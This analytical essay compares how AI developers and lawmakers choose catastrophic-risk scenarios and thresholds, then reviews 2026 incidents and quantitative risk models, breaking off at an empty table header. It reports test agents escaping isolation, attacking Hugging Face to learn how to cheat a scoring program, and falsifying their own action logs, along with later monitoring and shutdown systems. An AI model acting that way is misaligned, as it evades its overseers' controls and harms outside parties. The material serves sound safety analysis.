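OpenAI credited Meta's Frontier AI Framework as one influence on its five tests. In the framework's 2025 version, Meta first named the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. It then worked out scenarios that could lead to each one and asked whether a model would uniquely enable any of them. Starting from outcomes keeps planners focused on actual harm, but it tends to leave out capabilities that are dangerous only because of what they lead to. Meta's list covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not AI self-improvement.

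Google DeepMind also works backward from harm, much as an insurer does in a reverse stress test. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls those capabilities a Critical Capability Level. The company chose four areas where its early research suggested that significant or severe risks "may be most likely to arise," so it used at least a rough judgment of probability. The areas are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for AI research and misalignment.

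In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harms that are significant but not severe. They apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and to misalignment. For misalignment, the lower level concerns a model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation. OpenAI uses a similar term, Tracked Categories, for whole areas of risk.

The lower levels address a weakness of any high threshold for harm. If a company prepares only for attacks that would kill thousands, it may have nothing ready for a model that could help someone kill 200. A lower threshold also gives earlier warning, because a model can often do moderate harm before it can do severe harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the new levels an improvement but criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's internal judgment,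 with limited external accountability.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped its persuasion category, Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. It applies to models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing additional harm on a severe scale. The two companies had access to much the same research, but they disagreed on whether manipulation could be severe enough to be treated alongside biological weapons, and on whether testing a model before release was a sensible way to address it.

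Anthropic gives no number for the harms it plans for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. The version that took effect in July 2026, which was still current in early December, sets thresholds for four kinds of AI system:

- those that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons
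- those that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, with consequences at least comparable to those of Covid-19
- those with enough access and ability to sabotage important work in a way that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely
- those that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

Anthropic's case for including sabotage is close to an expected-loss argument. Its *Risk Report* (2026) prioritizes sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2%, for example, such sabotage would raise it to 3%. The added expected loss would be half the original expected loss from the catastrophe, which puts sabotage close to the worst threats on the list. This holds whether the original chance is 2% or 0.02%, so Anthropic can rank sabotage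 against its other threats without agreeing on a probability for any of them. It still has to judge whether a 50% increase is realistic, and it considered this at least plausible for models as capable as its own research scientists. Its second reason was that early work on sabotage would give it practice with problems it expected to meet later.

Anthropic is also more willing than OpenAI to keep a danger it can't measure well. It called the development of new biological and chemical weapons "an inherently uncertain threat model," and in February 2026 it rated the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty," while it rated its other three threats as very low. That uncertainty would count against including the danger if dangers had to be measurable. Anthropic also kept its threshold for automated research, though it acknowledged that the threshold had proven difficult to define in practice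 and revised it in April and again in July 2026.

Anthropic has also taken things off its list. Under its first policy, in 2023, a model capable of autonomous replication would automatically have required stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company reduced this threshold to a checkpoint that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. It explained that the original threshold had been a placeholder while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities required stronger safeguards at the levels first considered. OpenAI similarly decided six months later that replication was less urgent than it had first thought.

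| Danger | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Critical and tracked levels | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Covered with the above | Not listed |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Critical level | Not listed |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Critical level | Threshold |
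| Models that deceive or escape control | Research | Tracked level | Threshold, for sabotage |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Handled elsewhere | Critical level | Not listed |

All three companies include biological and chemical weapons and automated AI research. The most surprising difference is that Anthropic's list omits cyberattacks. Zvi Mowshowitz called the omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the company's August 2026 report. He understood the argument that a cyberattack alone might not be catastrophic enough to include, but thought that in practice Anthropic needed to deal with the risk.

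Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves out cyberattacks, which the company covers through its usage policy and security teams. Yet in a policy proposal, Anthropic listed offensive cyber operations among the four catastrophic risks on which governments should concentrate, along with biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The omission is consistent with the Responsible Scaling Policy's very high bar for harm, since an attack that shut down a country's hospitals for a week would be terrible but wouldn't threaten humanity's existence. But it also means that Anthropic's regular risk reports, which are meant to give the public the company's overall view of catastrophic risk, don't have to assess one of the dangers it wants governments to prioritize.

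### What the law puts on the list

Companies no longer fully control which scenarios they consider. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarizes these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The law also counts serious injuries.

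The California definition sets a far lower bar than OpenAI's. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times as high for deaths and 200 times as high for money. An attack on the scale of the 2005 London bombings would be catastrophic under the California definition if a model had materially contributed to it, but far too small to count as severe under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

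The words "single incident" narrow the definition again. If criminals used a model in one cyberattack that did $2 billion in damage, the attack would meet the financial threshold. If they used it in 100 unrelated attacks that did $50 million each, none would come close, even though the total damage would be $5 billion. Planners create the same problem when they split a risk into small scenarios and compare each one with a cutoff. A legislature has some reason to accept it here, because a single event is much easier to identify and report than a pattern of harm spread over thousands of victims.

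European rules start from the type of risk. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how they can meet them. The code requires developers to assess four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over a model
- harmful manipulation.

Systemic risk is a broader idea than catastrophic risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a sample framework for companies, based mainly on the code and secondarily on the California law (METR, 2025). In the August 2025 version, a risk is systemic if it could predictably do widespread damage to people's health, safety or basic rights, to a country's security, or to "society at large." Election interference could qualify even if it killed nobody and damaged no property.

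As a result, manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents a year after the company had dropped persuasion. In May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with the California and European rules. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document covers all four European risks. Its section on manipulation includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. It also covers loss of control and nuclear threats, which were only on the research list in 2025.

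Developers don't necessarily treat every risk on the legal list the same way. OpenAI set three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and loss of control, although it called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It set none for manipulation and said its approach to that risk was at an early stage. It also said it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but not yet for manipulation. Without a tier, the company has no particular test result at which it would consider a model too manipulative to release.

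OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release often works better against manipulation than testing it beforehand. This argument has some merit. A laboratory test can show how well a model changes one volunteer's mind, but the effect of an influence campaign also depends on how many fake accounts its operators run, who sees the posts and whether anybody believes them. A company can detect some of this by watching how people use its product. But monitoring can't start until people are using the model, and it doesn't work for models they download and run on their own computers. Google DeepMind's threshold could give a warning before release, if someone can devise a test that predicts what happens outside the laboratory.

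Companies and lawmakers influence each other. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by the time GovAI, a research center on AI governance, published its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI notes that these voluntary policies were a foundation for the California law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Lawmakers therefore began with dangers the companies had already chosen, then set a lower threshold for harm or added risks that some companies had left out.

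Companies can change their lists of scenarios much faster than legislatures can change laws. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, which let it correct thresholds soon after finding problems with them. Rules fixed in regulations can go out of date, as the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did. But a company can also drop a danger from its list because guarding against it has become expensive. A legal minimum limits what the company can drop and still lets it add scenarios of its own. Where laws set specific definitions, Anthropic addresses them in separate compliance documents so that its main policy can focus on the threats it considers worst.

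None of these lists includes gradual economic disruption. The California definition requires a single incident, and the four risks in the European code don't cover it, even though the broader European idea of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to society. Preparing for it falls mostly to the parts of government that handle employment, taxes and benefits. They don't test AI models and may learn what a new one can do only after employers have begun to use it.

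## How those choices held up in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Cyberattacks were already on OpenAI's list of dangers to track, but most of its safeguards applied when it released a model or used it widely inside the company, and it was only testing these agents. OpenAI was much better prepared for Astra, a model it rated Critical for cybersecurity within two months of the break-in. It had never given any model that rating before.

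### The Hugging Face break-in

The test measured how well agents could exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, estimates that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

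The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but expected the scoring program to reject any answer they had reached by a shortcut. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked, and they joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never turned on the check for shortcuts, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

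These figures are estimates. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on error-prone AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI agreed the scope with them and could remove non-public information, though they reported no unexplained removals that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI gives a similar account in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, acknowledging that its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of both the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

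The break-in fell far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but OpenAI still called it a "warning shot." One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), thought it might be the last such warning.

### What the 2025 framework had covered

The July attack involved long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, two abilities that OpenAI had left on its research list in 2025 without thresholds. Agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated.

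But OpenAI had described something close to the right scenario more than a year in advance. In the cybersecurity section of the 2025 framework, it warned that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might bypass the barriers and monitors around it, which could leave the company unable to control any other risk. OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment before any large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July test, had that rating.

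The gap was in which activities the safeguards had to cover. To measure a model's full ability, the framework called for testing a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, because testers learn little about whether a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to try. But this means running the most dangerous version of the model during the test. OpenAI planned to use test results to decide which safeguards a model needed, but in July the test itself caused the harm. Research that alters viruses carries a similar risk.

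The rules about which models to assess left another gap. The framework covered every frontier model that OpenAI planned to release, and internal agents if they were substantially more capable than earlier systems. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the attacking, and OpenAI did not plan to release it. Such a model could easily fall outside both rules.

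OpenAI later tested the safeguards it used at the time for released models and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that these safeguards were off during the July test as part of the procedure. If OpenAI is right, it already had the tools to prevent the break-in but did not use them in the test. Testers usually need to switch off only a model's refusals, and they can do that while leaving its monitors on.

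*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had identified part of the problem in 2025. It praised OpenAI for including the risks of using misaligned models internally, but called the proposed safeguards against those risks inadequate. It also objected that the framework didn't specify how confident OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI was already monitoring some of its models before July. It concentrated on frontier models in internal use and on major runs of reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI said in August that it had considered this work the riskiest because it could combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

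The model that escaped was one of those without monitoring. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company hadn't monitored it because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," Pachocki said. But a test of hacking skill should have ranked high by OpenAI's own reasoning, unless the company trusted the barriers around the agents to hold.

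There had also been a sign that they might not. The agents communicated through an internal service that supplied them with software. 日本時事新聞 reports that the service became unstable and went down on July 4, and that OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident the next day. The test that led to the attack began a few days later, and its agents could still use the service.

OpenAI's new system checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). It passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

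Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. If a company spends $1 billion a year running models for research, monitoring the riskiest quarter of that use would cost $50 million, and monitoring all of it $200 million. Monitoring selectively can save the company $150 million a year, but only if it correctly judges in advance which runs are dangerous.

In August OpenAI stopped relying on that judgment for its most capable models. It required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November it was monitoring all internal use of frontier models with tools, according to 日本時事新聞.

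### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's concern about Astra came from tests of what it could do, which is how the framework was supposed to work.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and promised to revise the framework |
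| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| Soon afterward | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI acted before it was certain, which is the most encouraging part of this record. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced its concern the day after reaching it and extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent. It took another 25 days to confirm the rating. By then, Astra had achieved a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

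Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to have committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers. It also trained the model to refuse more attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests in tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past this safeguard, so OpenAI also used separate programs to detect misuse.

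To see whether Astra would repeat the July attack, OpenAI gave it the hardest tasks from the same test and placed decoy targets nearby. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a model might behave better if it recognizes a decoy, and the test covers only one kind of failure. British planners also prepared for something too close to the last outbreak when they modeled the next new disease on SARS.

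### Slowing down instead of halting

OpenAI's pause in August was narrower than its 2025 rule for Critical models, which required it to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the work that did not meet its new security requirements, but some Astra training and evaluation met them and continued.

This was arguably consistent with the rule, because OpenAI did not confirm the Critical rating until September 1, and by then it had put stricter controls in place and judged them sufficient. But the framework also called for extreme caution and additional safeguards if the company only forecast that a model would reach Critical. In August, OpenAI was still working out many of those safeguards while parts of Astra's development continued. OpenAI slowed development substantially, but most readers would have expected "halt" to mean a complete stop.

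OpenAI more clearly missed another expectation. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It promised a revision only on August 18, when Astra might already have reached that level, and had apparently not published one by late November. On September 28, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no revision among its posts from October 7 to November 9. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's safeguards from training to release but does not update the framework. The Frontier Governance Framework dates from May, before the promise.

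This delay matters because the next Critical model may be close. OpenAI's published rule still calls for a halt, but the company has shown that it may continue some of the work under stricter controls. Outsiders can't tell in advance which controls would be enough.

### A second pause in September

On September 20, an agent in training escaped by using a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the new monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

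This was a clear improvement on July. OpenAI noticed the problem within minutes, and the agent had gained only limited access to the internet. But stopping the work took much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed in August for its most serious alerts. In November the company introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This will help only if the delay in September came from carrying out the order rather than from deciding to give it.

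### Anthropic acts on a forecast

OpenAI's thresholds depend mainly on what tests show a model can do. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research can also apply when the company only expects a large speed-up. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

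Five days earlier, METR (November 2026) had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

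So there was already some observed acceleration when Anthropic made its announcement. The two accounts can both be right, since faster improvement on well-specified tasks doesn't prove that research as a whole has sped up as much. But outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, since faster AI research elsewhere is part of the danger, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's summary.

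Acting on a forecast gives a company time to prepare for a danger, which OpenAI could have used in July. How much the forecast helps depends on what the company then has to do. Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outran its ability to control them. Meeting a threshold at Anthropic therefore doesn't automatically stop development. The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

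### Whether the thresholds or the break-in slowed OpenAI

Supporters of preparedness frameworks can point to Astra. OpenAI had defined a dangerous level of ability years before any model reached it, tested for it, and slowed work on a valuable product when a model came close. It was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

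The less flattering view is that OpenAI moved resources into safety only after its models had attacked another company. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) presented the pause and the shift of resources as a response to the escape. OpenAI's posts support much of this. Immediately after the break-in, the company suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On September 1, it wrote that the two-week training pause came after the incident and was meant to strengthen its research systems.

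The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which was responsible for this work, at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, according to an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). Nobody disputes that different leaders are responsible for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety. This gives each danger an expert owner, but the July attack combined hacking, autonomy and misalignment, so somebody also has to look for dangers that span these areas.

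Both views are partly right. The Critical threshold best explains the extra monitoring of Astra and the limits on its release, because OpenAI introduced both specifically for that model. The break-in best explains the rebuilt research systems and the monitoring of tests on less capable models. GPT-5.6 Sol's High rating had not been enough to prompt either change. OpenAI gave both reasons for the two-week pause, and the events came too close together to separate their effects.

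Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have handled either Astra or the break-in without the other. One year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the frameworks prevent catastrophes. Frameworks with a 20% chance of allowing a catastrophe each year would still avoid one in four years out of five, on average.

The events of 2026 provide even less evidence about biological weapons. OpenAI could stop its agents, repair its systems and try again, but if a model helped someone release a contagious virus, shutting down the model would not stop the outbreak.

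## Putting probabilities and prices on AI scenarios

AI developers' preparedness frameworks specify which model capabilities would require the developer to act, but not how much risk the developer will accept. Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical limits on the risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that American aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. Airlines that together flew 50 million hours a year would stay within this limit if they averaged no more than one such failure every 20 years.

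The UK's nuclear regulator considers it unacceptable for a plant to have a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 of killing a member of the public, and considers a chance below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

Engineers can calculate risks this small by combining the chances of separate failures, because they know a reactor's parts and how each one fails, but an AI model has no such list of parts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, makes errors that can look like correct answers, and reaches its outputs in ways people can't easily inspect. The European code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modeling from developers, but there is no consensus on what that is.

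### Capability thresholds as a substitute

Developers use capability thresholds because they can test what a model does more reliably than they can estimate the harm it will cause. Koessler and colleagues accept this for now but want companies to derive the thresholds from an explicit limit on risk.

Suppose a regulator allows a new model to raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people by at most 0.1 percentage points. Analysts estimate that 20 groups a year would attempt such an attack, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of success without AI, so the yearly chance is about 0.2%. Under the regulator's limit, the model can raise each group's chance to at most 1.5 in 10,000. Analysts would work out which test results correspond to that increase, and the developer would set its capability threshold at those results. The developer could then test each new model against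 the threshold without estimating the risk again.

Under this method, a company must decide how much risk it will accept before it has a finished product to sell, and it can replace one safeguard with another that meets the same limit. But the threshold is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. If 200 groups would attempt an attack instead of the estimated 20, the same threshold would allow ten times the intended increase in risk. A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them, and they think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits.

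*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) collects the few numbers that companies have put into their thresholds. The coding company Magic chose a tenfold cut in the cost of a cyberattack. Meta referred to software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. OpenAI's 2023 draft used a doubling of attackers' productivity, but the company later dropped that measure. xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. All of these measure ability or harm, and none limits how likely the harm may be.

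### From a hacking test to a yearly loss

To derive a threshold from a risk limit, analysts need a model that connects test scores to harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, each for a different combination of attacker, target and method. In one, gangs of about ten people break into businesses with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public website, then steal data, lock files and demand a ransom.

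The first calculation leaves AI out:

10 gangs × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million per success = $102 million a year

The 6.4% is the product of the chances of completing each stage, such as 65% for moving from one computer to others on the network and 80% for locking the files. The $0.8 million is $650,000 in recovery costs plus an average ransom of $165,000, assuming 30% of victims pay.

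To add AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to take part. The experts imagined a gang whose AI could solve a particular task, then estimated how many such gangs there would be, how often they would attack, how likely each stage of an attack would be to succeed, and how much damage would follow. Each expert was asked for 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They discussed their answers, then revised them.

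A computer then repeatedly picked one expert, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. The results form a distribution of possible yearly losses. Asking experts for thousands of estimates was impractical, so an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios by simulating five different cybersecurity experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss, most of all for phishing, in which attackers trick people with fake messages. It appeared to reduce the loss from state espionage and from ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations for these reductions. Claude predicted that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. It also gave narrower ranges than those in the no-AI calculation, which lowered the average for reasons unrelated to hacking.

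The estimates are very uncertain. In the small-business scenario, Claude put the number of gangs between 4 and 58 and their chance of getting into the network between 18% and 93%. Raising both from the bottom of their ranges to the top multiplies the expected loss by about 80. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in losses from AI than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times larger. In the simulations based on the experts' estimates, at least three-quarters of the losses fell below the average, so a minority of very bad outcomes determined much of the expected loss. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

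They think publishing figures lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, so the disagreement here was mostly about quantities, such as how many gangs AI would attract and how much damage those gangs would do. Police and insurance records might settle that, but better hacking tests won't.

### A newer estimate, and what it can support

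A risk model that depends on test scores also becomes outdated quickly. By July 2026, AI could solve about 93% of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity test, which was too many for the test to distinguish between strong AI systems. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No AI system had completed it before 2026. That April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

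Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. They calculated that this yearly loss would rise by $67.9 billion if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview over the internet. But the starting figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would put the increase between about $14 billion and $136 billion. The calculation also leaves out defenders' potential use of AI. About 73% of the increase comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where they think defensive AI is most advanced. If defenders prevented three-quarters of that part, the increase would fall to $30.7 billion.

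Even with the lowest starting figure and this much defense, the increase is about $6 billion a year. That is well above the $1 billion benchmark that Anterola and colleagues took from California's law, although the law's figure applies to a single incident. However, every version of the calculation uses the paper's assumptions about how much AI helps attackers, which is the main thing in dispute.

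The model is much less useful for deciding whether to offer restricted access. To bring the increase below $1 billion, customer checks and other safeguards would have to cut attackers' use of the AI to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Finding out whether they do would require data on how often criminals pass the identity checks or get around the AI's refusals, and much of that data may not be public.

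Anterola and colleagues propose a capability threshold that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the whole simulated attack at all. The rule would have to fix how much computing power the model may use, because a model that always fails with a small amount may succeed with more.

They gave no figure for biological weapons because the evidence was too thin. A group's overall chance of success is its chances at each stage multiplied together, so if it already has a 50% chance of getting through the planning stage, perfect advice on planning can at most double the total. AI could raise the risk much further by helping with the hardest stages, such as stabilizing and spreading the agent, but researchers have no agreed way to test for that. Analysts can therefore estimate the risk from common cybercrimes better than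 the risk from the attacks that worry them most.

### Paying to avoid extinction

For human extinction, there are no past losses at all to start from. The Stanford economist Charles Jones instead started from the price that people put on their own survival. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, a figure that reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), a 1% chance that AI kills everyone is therefore worth avoiding at a cost of:

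1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

This is more than annual US GDP per person, about $86,000. Spread over 20 years, it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In Jones's fuller economic model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in most of the cases he considered, even if future generations were given no weight. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

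The answer depends mainly on how large the risk is and how much of it the money would remove. The simple version of the calculation gives these limits on yearly spending over 20 years:

| Share of the risk removed | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8% of GDP | 0.58% of GDP |
| Half | 2.9% | 0.29% |
| A tenth | 0.58% | 0.06% |

The estimate of a 1% risk within 20 years is disputed, as the gap between experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament suggests. The share of that risk that spending would remove is even harder to estimate. Spending 1% of GDP a year would break even if it lowered the risk from 1% to about 0.83%. In the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $300 billion, and nobody knows whether researchers could use that much money well each year, or what it would achieve if they could.

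The amount worth spending also depends on whose lives count. *preventing the terminator scenario*, a post on the blog klementoninvesting, reports that Jones's model would justify spending 29.5% of GDP a year if people also valued future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to remove a 1% risk. That calculation assumes safe AI would bring 30% annual growth, so extinction would deprive people of an extremely rich future as well as their present lives.

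Multiplying probability by severity can also produce the infinite expected loss that Weitzman and Nordhaus debated. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, notes that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite. Jones avoids this by giving each living person a finite value. The calculation is a good argument for taking a 1% risk seriously, but organizations can't use it to set a budget until someone can estimate what the spending would achieve.

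### Marginal risk

Before releasing a model, a developer can consider its marginal risk, which is the danger the release would add beyond what existing tools and rival models already pose. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one protects nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits.

Limits on added risk can fail when every developer counts the risk from others' releases as part of its baseline. Suppose that the yearly chance of a major attack is 1%, and ten developers each refuse to release anything that would raise it by more than half a percentage point. The first release raises the chance to 1.5%. The second developer treats 1.5% as its starting point and raises the chance to 2%. After ten releases the chance is 6%. Every developer has kept to its limit, but the total increase is ten times that limit.

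Marginal risk can also make it hard to reverse a mistake. If two equally dangerous models lack safeguards, the chance of an attack might be 5% when at least one is available and 1% when neither is. Each developer can correctly calculate that withdrawing its model alone would not lower the risk, so both models stay on the market.

A fixed baseline prevents the first problem. Murray and colleagues compared AI-assisted attacks with attacks without AI, and one of OpenAI's tests for whether to track a danger uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. But a fixed baseline becomes less useful for individual decisions over time, because the increase measured from it includes risk that a single company can no longer prevent. A sensible developer would use the fixed baseline to see how much total risk has risen, and marginal risk to judge what its own release would change.

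Neither measure stops rivals from releasing dangerous models. Anthropic calls AI safety "a collective action problem," and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its framework will protect society only if other developers take similar precautions. Anterola and colleagues therefore want a minimum threshold for all developers, with outside audits. No law enforces one yet. California can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for having a weaker one than its competitors.

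### What insurers will cover

Insurance gives a company another reason to care about risk, because a more dangerous company should have to pay a higher premium. Insurers can't cover every kind of loss, though. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense the standard criteria for an insurable risk into six. The table applies them to three AI losses, and the answers are an interpretation:

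| Criterion | Chatbot misleads one customer | Fault in a model that thousands of firms use | AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
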